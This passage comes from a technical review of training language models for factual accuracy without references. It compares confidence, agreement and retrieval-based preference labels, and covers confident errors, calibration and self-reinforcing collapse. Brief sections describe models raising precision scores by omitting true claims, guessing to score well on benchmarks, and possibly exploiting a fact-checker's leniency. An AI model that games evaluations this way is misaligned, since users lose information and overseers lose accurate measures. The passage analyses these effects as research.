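| Llama-2-7B | Medical | 63.5% | 70.4% | 78.3% | 47% |
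| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Biographies | 74.8% | 81.2% | 83.1% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Medical | 63.6% | 64.5% | 68.2% | 20% |

Confidence labels produced most of the gain that retrieval-verified labels did on biographies, but less than half of it on medical questions. Retrieval-verified labels did better in all six comparisons, so the ranking is fairly secure even though the test sets were small (59 people and 50 medical conditions).

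The exact shares are much less reliable, because a ratio of two differences can change a lot when either one shifts by a few points. In the ICLR version, the share for Llama-2 on biographies falls from 75% to 50%. By contrast, in the 2023 version's tests of design choices, confidence labels took Llama-1 as high as 84.0% on biographies and 71.1% on medical questions, both above its results with retrieval. Those are the best results from six variants, so they probably overstate the method's benefit, but they make it hard to believe that the 16% share on medical questions is stable.

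There are still plausible reasons for confidence labels to do worse in medicine. A question about a symptom can have several right answers, and the model's replies will then look inconsistent even if they are all true. The yes/no questions that GPT-3.5 writes for medical claims cause further errors. The cause is unlikely to be that models' uncertainty is less informative in medicine, because Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found Pearson correlations of −0.67 for GPT-3.5 and −0.71 for Yi-34B-Chat on descriptions of diseases, close to their results on biographies. The weaker training results are another sign that a good correlation across topics does not guarantee good labels.

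### Precision gained by omission

Claim counts show a difference that precision doesn't show, so the next table gives the change in the average number of correct and incorrect claims per response after training.

| Model and task | Correct, FactTune-MC | Incorrect, FactTune-MC | Correct, FactTune-FS | Incorrect, FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | −3.2 | −9.2 | +1.0 | −8.4 |
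| Llama-1, medical | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −1.8 |
| Llama-2, biographies | −0.9 | −3.1 | +4.9 | −3.2 |
| Llama-2, medical | −0.3 | −2.0 | +0.8 | −3.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | +1.9 | −1.6 | +0.9 | −2.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat, medical | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Training on confidence labels reduced errors in Llama-1 and Llama-2 biographies about as much as training on retrieval-verified labels did, and slightly more for Llama-1. But it did not increase the number of correct claims. Llama-2 wrote 12.2 correct claims per biography before DPO, 17.1 after training on retrieval-verified labels and 11.3 after training on confidence labels. With confidence labels, Llama-1's biographies shrank by almost half, from 25.9 claims to 13.5, and about a quarter of the net reduction was correct claims.

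This fits how the labels work, because confidence labels penalise true details that the model is unsure of, while Wikipedia can support an obscure detail as well as a famous one. In the medical results for Llama-1 and the chat model, by contrast, confidence labels made the models write more correct claims and more incorrect ones. Precision rose slightly because the added claims were correct a little more often than the existing ones.

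Dropping a true claim never raises precision by itself. Precision rises when a model drops a group of claims that are false more often than its claims in general. If a response has factual precision *f*, and a share *q* of the dropped claims are false, precision rises when

$$q > 1 - f$$

If a model has 50% precision, dropping claims improves its score only when more than half of the dropped claims are false. At 80%, just over a fifth is enough, so the model can drop almost four true claims for every false one and still improve its score. At 95%, it can drop almost 19. Omission is therefore a bigger concern for accurate models than for the Llama models of 2023.

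For example, ACPO raised Phi-3's precision on LongFact by almost five points, even though nearly two thirds of what the model dropped was true. Whether this is an improvement depends on the user. A patient looking up drug interactions might reasonably accept that loss, while someone who asked for as many specific details as possible, as the LongFact prompts do, might not.

Retrieval doesn't prevent omission either. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, DPO led to much shorter answers even though the preference pairs came from VeriScore, an automated fact-checking measure that uses web searches. Min and colleagues listed recall as future work when they introduced FActScore. Until a comparison measures recall, the number of correct claims is a useful substitute.

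### ACPO against FactAlign

Chen and colleagues compared ACPO, which trains on agreement labels, with FactAlign, which trains on claim labels that FActScore produces using GPT-3.5 and a Wikipedia search. They trained both on the same LongFact prompts. In their main results, ACPO is more precise in three of four settings and leads by 1.95 points on average.

In those results, FactAlign sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.5, while ACPO always picked the most probable token. When both use the same decoding, the lead falls to 1.2 points, according to an appendix. The table shows precision under both conditions, with claim counts from the same-decoding test.

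| Model | Test set | FactAlign at 0.5 | FactAlign, matched decoding | ACPO | FactAlign claims | ACPO claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LongFact | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 118.2 | 143.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Biographies | 57.1% | 57.6% | 58.0% | 58.1 | 68.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | LongFact | 81.2% | 82.6% | 84.6% | 112.2 | 70.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | Biographies | 47.1% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 97.3 | 67.1 |

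With matched decoding, ACPO and FactAlign have nearly the same precision on Llama-3. ACPO is one point lower on LongFact and 0.4 points higher on biographies, and it makes more claims on both. Multiplying the number of claims by precision gives roughly 118 correct claims on LongFact for ACPO and 98 for FactAlign, but ACPO also makes about six more errors. A developer who wants detailed answers could reasonably prefer the ACPO model there despite its lower precision.

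Phi-3 accounts for most of ACPO's average lead, but ACPO's Phi-3 responses are much shorter than FactAlign's. A larger share of their claims is correct, but they contain substantially fewer correct claims overall. On LongFact, ACPO's model makes about 60 correct claims and 11 incorrect ones, compared with 93 and 20 for FactAlign's. On biographies, the estimates are 35 correct and 32 incorrect for ACPO, and 47 and 50 for FactAlign.

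The methods also differ in how they train the model. ACPO runs DPO for 25 epochs on 2,097 pairs of whole responses. FactAlign uses Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from unpaired examples marked good or bad, and it also uses labels on individual claims. Any difference in results could therefore come from the labels, the loss or the length of training. To isolate the effect of the labels, Chen and colleagues would have to score the same 30 responses per prompt against Wikipedia, choose the top and bottom ones, and run the same DPO training.

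Their results show that a model trained without retrieval can match one trained with it on this measure. They are much weaker evidence that labels based on agreement are better than labels based on Wikipedia. That would be surprising, given how many errors a threshold of two matching sentences lets through.

### The dispute over the best internal signal

Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-judgement works better than sampling-based confidence. Chen and colleagues say research has shown that agreement between responses outperforms both self-judgement and FactTune-MC's confidence score. Both claims are broader than the evidence for them.

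Zhang and colleagues reran FactTune-MC on their own biography prompts, and it raised Llama-1's FActScore from 30.72% to 30.92% and Llama-2's from 40.54% to 42.71%. Their SK-Tuned judge did much better, but it was trained using gold answers. The fair comparison is with raw P(True), which is strictly reference-free and beat FactTune-MC by only 0.41 points on Llama-1 and 0.02 on Llama-2.

The near-zero gain for Llama-1 is still striking, because Tian and colleagues had reported a gain of 21.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest the reason may be that they used fewer training prompts, covering 50 people compared with Tian and colleagues' 296. This can't be the whole explanation, since labels from the SK-Tuned judge produced a gain of 7.6 points with the same prompts. But it could contribute, because noisier labels need more examples before their errors average out.

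The choice of people may matter as well. Tian and colleagues wrote prompts about well-known individuals, while Zhang and colleagues drew names from the FActScore set, which includes very obscure people. Before preference training, Llama-1's precision was 56.8% on the well-known individuals and 30.7% on the FActScore names. If a model knows little about most of the people, its ten or thirty biographies of each may contain few good examples to reinforce.

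The two experiments also changed the length of the biographies in opposite directions. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, Llama-1 made about half as many claims after training. In the rerun, it made more, with correct claims rising from 7.70 to 10.98 per biography and incorrect ones from 16.92 to 21.33. Both experiments used the same base model, so the method is probably sensitive to details of the setup beyond the number of prompts.

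Zhang and colleagues also tried two labels based on agreement between short answers to the same TruthfulQA question. The semantic-equivalence variant groups answers with the same meaning and marks every answer in the largest group as preferred. The universal self-consistency variant uses GPT-3.5 to pick the answer most consistent with the others and marks every answer in its group as preferred. The table shows the percentage of answers rated truthful, then the percentage rated both truthful and informative.

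| Source of labels | Llama-1, truthful | Llama-1, both | Llama-2, truthful | Llama-2, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.4 | 26.9 | 50.4 | 39.0 |
| Semantic equivalence | 33.3 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 42.3 |
| Universal self-consistency | 41.9 | 38.8 | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| Raw P(True) | 42.9 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| SK-Tuned judge | 47.4 | 45.8 | 55.1 | 53.4 |

The SK-Tuned judge scores highest in every column. Among the methods that don't use gold answers, the ranking depends on the model. On the combined measure, raw P(True) beats both agreement methods for Llama-1 and loses to both for Llama-2. Each of the two variants lowered the share of Llama-2's answers rated truthful by about six points, as raw P(True) did, although Zhang and colleagues write that the variants consistently improve factuality. The combined score rose because the models gave more informative answers.

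Zhang and colleagues also did not test either agreement variant on biographies. Both variants compare whole answers, while ACPO groups sentences, so these results provide little evidence about ACPO.

Chen and colleagues base the opposite conclusion on *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares how well different confidence measures predict the quality of long answers, and two of its researchers later worked on ACPO. The agreement method compares an answer with other samples from the same model. In self-evaluation, the model either says whether the answer is true or grades it, and repeats this several times. The figures below are correlations with answer quality, averaged over five models.

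| Dataset | Agreement | Graded self-evaluation | True/false self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| QAMPARI (questions with lists of answers) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| ELI5 (open-ended explanations) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| CNNDM (news summaries) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Agreement leads by a wide margin on the two datasets that ask for specific facts but falls slightly behind graded self-evaluation on the other two. Huang and colleagues suggest that consistency is easier to measure when answers consist of facts. Two good explanations or summaries may have little in common.

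The study doesn't settle the dispute, because it tests different methods from the disputed ones. Its models evaluate a whole answer at once, whereas Zhang and colleagues' judge evaluates one claim at a time. Grading a paragraph that contains one wrong date may be much harder for a model than rejecting the date by itself. The main comparison also includes no method based on questions about individual claims, so it can't show that agreement beats FactTune-MC's score.

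The target is different too. GPT-4 rated answer quality on three of the datasets, where relevance and coherence can matter as well as factual accuracy. For QAMPARI, Huang and colleagues matched the answers against a list of correct ones. They did not use FActScore or train models on preference labels from these signals.

They fine-tuned the judge, Llama-2-13B, on GPT-4's evaluations, which lowered the correlation of its graded self-evaluation on ASQA from 0.18 to 0.14. Adding ASQA's own answers to the training data raised it to 0.24, while agreement reached 0.55 with the same data. SK-Tuning may have succeeded where this failed because it used far more examples and a simpler task, a true/false verdict on one short answer.

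The two studies favour agreement over asking a model to grade an entire factual answer, but they don't settle whether agreement also beats P(True) for single claims. The newer correlations on biographies somewhat favour checking claims against other responses over asking separate questions, but they also come from work on detection. A convincing answer would require scoring one set of responses with all three signals and with Wikipedia, then training the same model on each set of labels.

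### How far FActScore can settle the comparison

FActScore both supplies the labels for FactTune-FS and ranks the trained models, which could favour retrieval-verified labels. For example, if the automated checker accepts vague claims too easily, FactTune-FS will learn to write vague claims and score highly for them. FactTune-MC cannot learn directly from the checker's mistakes, because its labels don't come from FActScore. The shares recovered may therefore understate how well confidence labels perform.

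There is reasonable evidence that FActScore tracks human judgement in general. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.88 between the two in a small annotation study. But FActScore may work less well on a model trained to score highly on it. Tian and colleagues therefore hired people to check responses from Llama-1 before and after FactTune-FS training.

| Task | Judge | Before | FactTune-FS | Gain in points |
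|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Humans | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical | Humans | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

The human ratings confirm that training on retrieval-verified labels produced large improvements. On biographies, FActScore scores both models too high but measures the gain almost exactly. On medical questions, the FActScore gain is about 1.5 times the gain in human ratings. If FActScore exaggerated Llama-2's medical gain from retrieval-verified labels by the same factor, but measured the gain from confidence labels correctly, then confidence labels would recover about 72% of the retrieval gain instead of 47%. This assumption favors confidence labels, since FActScore may exaggerate both gains.

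The human check did not include FactTune-MC, so we don't know whether its gains hold up equally well. The check also relied on Wikipedia. Tian and colleagues told each person which article to use, so the check could catch mistakes by the automated checker but not gaps in the article. They also had GPT-4 count errors, and its counts correlated closely with FActScore's, but these counts too are a language model's judgements.

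The same bias should favor FactAlign over ACPO, because only FactAlign was trained on FActScore's labels, which share the test's source of truth. That makes it more impressive that ACPO kept pace with FactAlign on Llama-3. The LongFact scores are less certain, however. LongFact's prompts have no topic names to identify the right article, so Chen and colleagues had to search all of Wikipedia for relevant passages, and a true claim can count as an error if the search misses the page that supports it.

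## How often are models confidently and consistently wrong?

Reference-free labels don't rely on searches that can fail, but they miss confident errors. How much this matters depends on what share of a model's errors are false answers it gives consistently rather than guesses.

Checking whether samples agree is a good way to detect guesses, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The disagreement alone shows that at least two of the answers are wrong, and in fact all three are, because his birthday is in the autumn.

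Suppose a model answers two questions wrong in every sample. On the first, it spreads its answers evenly over ten dates. On the second, it names one city in 90% of samples and a different city in the rest.

| | Ten wrong dates | One dominant wrong city |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new sample repeats the answer | 10% | 90% |
| Typical largest group of 20 answers | 4 or 5 | 18 |
| FactTune-MC score | 0.20 or 0.25 | 0.90 |
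| Entropy | 2.30 | 0.33 |

The dates get a suitably low score. The wrong city gets the same score a correct one would, and taking more samples only makes the estimate of the 90% more precise.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, would produce errors even if all of the text were true. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the simpler task if a researcher counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that often gets this wrong must also generate errors:

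$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err<sub>valid</sub> is its rate of mistakes on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern. If many people's birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. With *s* as the share of training examples whose fact appears only once and *N* as the number of examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability,

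$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

If *s* is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates for each person, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

The bound applies to base models because pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training loss. A model could avoid errors by saying "I don't know", but it would no longer match the text it learned from.

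The theory sets a minimum for errors but not for confident errors, which is fairly good news for reference-free labels. A calibrated model that has never seen someone's birthday should spread its guesses over the calendar, so checking whether its answers agree will catch most of the wrong ones. But a calibrated model still makes some confident errors, since one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is false.

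### Where confident errors come from

The bounds assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, but real text contains some. If 90% of the passages that answer a question repeat a misconception, a base model that predicts text perfectly will repeat it in 90% of its answers. Its confidence then reflects how common the claim is, not how likely it is to be true. Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA in 2022 to measure how far models mimic such human falsehoods. P(True) came close to chance on it for several small models. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

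Models can also apply the wrong pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least five answers agreed on the same wrong number. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, since it reads the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts the letters reliably. Unfamiliar questions can cause similar errors. A model may fail when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because such questions are rare in its training text.

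Post-training can make a model more confident without giving it more knowledge. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so on those nine a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

The same scoring also favours repeating one guess. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 40% and two others 30% each, and these probabilities are accurate. If the model samples from the three, it will be right 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 34% of the time, but if it always gives the first, it will be right 40% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model to give the first answer every time. All of its samples will then agree, although the answer has a 60% chance of being wrong.

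### Errors that recur in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

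Self-consistent errors can therefore become a larger share of all errors as models improve. For example, if inconsistent errors fall from 20% of answers to 5% while self-consistent errors stay at 5%, the self-consistent share rises from a fifth to a half.

The definition is less strict than it looks because the responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the most likely answer more likely to repeat. For example, if a one-token wrong answer has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1.0 and the only alternative has 10%, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 99% at 0.5. The chance that all 15 samples repeat it is then 83%, compared with 21% at 1.0.

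Tan and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Trained probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

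Semantic entropy does poorly on these errors largely because of how they were defined. The researchers selected errors on which every sample agrees, while samples for some correct answers vary, so the errors can look more certain. The P(True) result is more informative because the researchers did not use P(True) to select the errors. It shows that a model's judgment of its own answer can still help when all its samples agree, though in some cases only slightly.

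The probe is a small classifier that detects errors from the model's internal activations. It did best on self-consistent errors, but it is trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so its labels would not be strictly reference-free.

A second model may also help, because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe of a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

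### Confident errors on facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked each one again with a different introduction, written either in a child's voice or as a story about two students who only need to pass a test. In 10% to 40% of the new wrong answers, the model's certainty was above the study's threshold.

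In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 56 more natural prompts. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, then placed it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for an answer grounded in facts. Across several prompt styles, the models gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they had known. With the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of such errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends of these ranges gives rough outer limits of 0.3% and 6% for the share of known questions that models get wrong with high certainty.

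An answer counts as "highly certain" if the model's certainty passes a threshold, which the researchers chose for each model to best separate right answers from wrong ones in an equal mix. The threshold can be well below 100%, and in one case in the earlier study it was a probability of only 0.5. The share of errors that count as highly certain also depends on how certainty is measured. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it was 39.6% by token probability but 20.0% by semantic entropy.

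Mistral's highly certain errors recur across prompts more than chance would predict. When it answered the same questions under two different prompts, these errors had an average overlap of 41%, measured as the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets of errors of the same size had an overlap of 14%.

Asking a separate question and counting only the answers that match the claim could catch many of these errors, because the model gives the right answer when asked more plainly. Comparing full responses to the same prompt, as ACPO does, is less likely to help if that prompt causes the error.

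Neither study measures how often models hold stable false beliefs, because both leave out questions that the model never answers correctly. In *HACK*, these made up about 30% of the questions in TriviaQA and 60% to 64% of those in Natural Questions. Some of the model's answers to these questions must be scattered guesses and others repeated errors, but the published split does not show how many there are of each. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues explicitly leave to future work the cases where a model is certain of a wrong answer.

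### Errors with at least 95% confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, count errors whether or not the model knows the answer. They asked base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters 22,267 factual questions. They define a confident error as a wrong answer whose tokens have an average (geometric mean) probability of at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real factual mistakes.

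They then sampled ten new answers to 1,000 of the questions with confident errors, at a temperature of 0.7. The error persisted in 68.4% of cases for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. The paper describes these figures both as the share of errors that recurred in every sample and as the share of all samples that repeated the error, so it is unclear which is meant. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered persistence to 44.1% and 49.5%, so fewer of these errors would look consistent if labels were based on more varied samples.

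Self-consistency could hardly separate the confident errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. But this comparison used only answers with at least 0.95 confidence, 500 wrong and 500 right for each model. Self-consistency relies on disagreement between samples, and this selection removes most of the answers on which samples disagree. The figures therefore don't describe how it performs in general, and its AUROCs for inconsistent errors in Tan and colleagues' study were much higher. The Qwen results also contain a mistake somewhere, because they list a false-positive rate of zero at a 95% detection rate, which is impossible with an AUROC of 0.516.

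In the same comparison, the entropy of the model's final-layer probabilities for the next token had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. This suggests that other internal signals may carry more information than agreement when a model is very confident. However, the average token probability did almost as well, at 0.661 and 0.723. Both measures would take little compute because they don't require extra samples.

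### Base or post-trained models as sources of labels

Huang, Li and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models make 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions. Part of the increase arises because the tuned models also give more confident answers that are correct. The table below shows the share of confident answers that are wrong, calculated from their counts, which is a more useful figure for labeling.

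| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |

A calibrated model should get at most 5% of these answers wrong. All five base models meet that standard, but none of the instruction-tuned models do. The exact error rates are uncertain, since another set of counts in the paper gives 1.1% for the base Mistral-7B and 15.4% for the instruction-tuned version, but by those counts too, only the base model meets the standard.

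The increase builds up over the stages of post-training. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose intermediate stages are public, the same calculation gives 4% for the base model, 8% after supervised fine-tuning, 12% after DPO and 13% after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Confident errors are most common for fairly obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get 10 to 10,000 views a month. At least for post-trained models, this weakens the argument that thin coverage in the training text leads to low confidence.

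Other studies report similar results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six pairs of models and finds that instruction tuning raises accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but calibration error by 13.1 points. Using the chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, adds 2.7 points of calibration error. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

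The most relevant study for sampling-based labels is Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues' *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0 and measured confidence much as FactTune-MC does, but grouped the answers by meaning instead of by matching words. Base models with up to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on four datasets when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

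The explanation extends the argument about training loss from single statements to meanings. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its answers agree. It could reduce its loss by giving less probability to every wording of its main answer, so pretraining should remove the mismatch. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. That is much harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning it has not yet produced.

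Overconfidence after post-training may be partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. But better calibration doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of responses, which preference labels depend on. When Huang, Li and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the AUROC of self-consistency on very confident answers rose by only about 0.01.

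A base model therefore looks like the safer choice for scoring short factual answers, even when the developer is training its post-trained version. But a base model may know slightly less or be harder to prompt, and even if it is well calibrated on trivia on average, it can still be confidently wrong when its training text repeats a misconception.

A developer who has only the post-trained model can try leaving out the chat template. When Huang, Li and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B a bare question, its confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, though the base model made only 63.

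## Does training on these labels entrench the model's errors?

If a model's most common answer to a question is false, rewarding agreement among its samples should make that answer even more common. Training that moves probability towards answers the model already favoured is called sharpening. It can raise average accuracy when most favoured answers are right, but still make particular errors harder to correct.

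### What one round does to a majority answer

The simplest case is a question with a short answer. The developer samples many answers, gives the most common one a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, and trains the model to earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model for this goal multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales. If the majority answer starts with probability *p*, its new probability is

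$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

The odds of the majority answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/β), whether or not that answer is true.

Suppose a model names the same wrong birthplace 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds by 2.72, raising them to 4.08 and the probability to 80%. A second round changes nothing if the penalty still measures drift from the original model, because the optimum is still 80%. But if the developer resets the penalty to measure drift from the newly trained model, the odds are multiplied by 2.72 again and the probability reaches 92%. A smaller β increases the probability more per round. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and a single round trained to its optimum would raise the probability above 99.99%.

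He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that repeated rounds of this kind, with the penalty reset each time, lead to a model that always gives its initial majority answer. They assume that the majority answer stays the same and that every update makes it more probable. Near the end, the total probability of all other answers is multiplied by exp(−1/β) each round, so with β = 1 about 37% of it remains. Actual training is slower because each update goes only part of the way to the optimum.

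Assuming a stable majority is safest when the developer takes many samples per vote. With three samples and two possible answers, an answer with a probability of 40% wins the vote, and so receives the reward, about 35% of the time. Once the leading answer reaches a probability of 92%, the other answer wins only 2% of votes. A wrong majority therefore has some chance of being overturned early in training but almost none later.

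### How average accuracy can rise while errors harden

A fully sharpened model answers each question either always correctly or never correctly. Its single-sample accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions whose majority answer was correct at the start.

In this example, the model's most probable answer to each of 100 questions has a probability of 60%. That answer is right on 70 of the questions. On the other 30, it is wrong, and the right answer has a probability of 30%. The table shows what happens with β = 1 when the developer resets the penalty after each round.

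| Stage | Probability of the favourite | Accuracy, favourite right | Accuracy, favourite wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| After one round | 80% | 80% | 15% | 61% |
| After two rounds | 92% | 92% | 6% | 66% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Overall accuracy rises by 19 points, but on 30 questions the model no longer gives the right answer, which it used to give almost a third of the time. These errors also become harder to detect, because the chance that three samples all give the same wrong answer rises from 22% at the start to 77% after two rounds.

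Sharpening can also lower average accuracy. Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions. On 45 of them, its most likely answer is right and has a probability of 80%. On the other 55, its most likely answer is wrong, and the right answer has a probability of 40%. Sampling one answer per question gives an accuracy of 58% before training, which falls towards 45% as the model gives its most likely answer more often. Whether training helps depends on whether the model's most likely answers are right more often than its single samples are now.

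### ACPO's second round

The closest direct evidence on factuality comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran a second round of ACPO on Phi-3. They generated new responses with the first-round model, scored them by how much they agreed with one another, and trained again. The table shows the results on biographies, with the numbers of correct and incorrect claims estimated from the averages.

| Model | Consistency score | Factual precision | Claims | Correct | Incorrect |
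|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −5.61 | 42.9% | 85.3 | 37 | 49 |
| After one round | 1.27 | 51.8% | 67.1 | 35 | 32 |
| After two rounds | 2.30 | 48.2% | 80.5 | 39 | 42 |

Consistency and precision both rose in the first round. In the second, consistency rose again but precision fell by 3.6 points. The model added about four correct claims and nine incorrect ones per biography. Precision still fell, from 54.0% to 51.8%, when the most consistent of several responses was chosen.

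Chen and colleagues think the likely cause is overfitting, because the model had already trained for 25 epochs on the LongFact prompts. If so, it became more consistent in ways that suited those prompts but did not carry over to biographies. This is plausible, and testing the model on new LongFact questions would help check it. If precision fell there too, the mismatch between the two kinds of prompt could not be the whole explanation.

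Sharpening would also raise consistency without necessarily improving precision. The longer biographies in the second round may have contributed too, since the consistency score is a sum. These results come from one model on one test set, and averages can't show which false claims became more common. Still, a developer who used the consistency score to decide when to stop would have chosen the worse of the two trained models.

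### Longer training on mathematical reasoning

Researchers have studied self-labelling over many more rounds in mathematical reasoning, where a program can check final answers against known ones. The model usually labels its new samples after every update, so these experiments test the feedback loop directly, but on maths problems instead of factual claims.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, rewarding responses that agreed with the majority answer. On three sets of competition problems, the model at first matched or outscored one trained on true answers. Then its scores fell while the majority-vote reward continued to rise. The rewards also became less accurate.

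In one experiment that varied four settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. The most stable configuration lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Rewarding a response's total probability led to very short answers, while rewarding low entropy led to repetition. With majority voting, the decline was more gradual than with either.

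He and colleagues trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems, using a reward for low entropy. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's existing preference.

Models also differ in how long they can train this way. Base models collapsed sooner than versions fine-tuned on example responses when He and colleagues compared them. This need not conflict with the evidence that base models are better calibrated on short factual answers, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models lose that calibration when they reason step by step, as they do on maths problems.

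He and colleagues suggest using the number of training steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. Measuring that accuracy requires the true answers, although they say their method doesn't need them. A developer without true answers would need another way to detect the collapse.

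In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on maths with true labels, with all the majority-vote labels, and with only the correct majority-vote labels. Training on all the majority-vote labels produced the familiar rise and fall, and the labels became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable, but this isn't a reference-free remedy because finding them requires knowing the answers.

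### Buying a few true labels

Wang and colleagues then asked which true labels would be most worth buying. Each response in a group gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. The researchers measured the distance between the advantages that the majority answer produces and those that the true answer would produce:

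$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{G} (A_j - \tilde{A}_j)^2}$$

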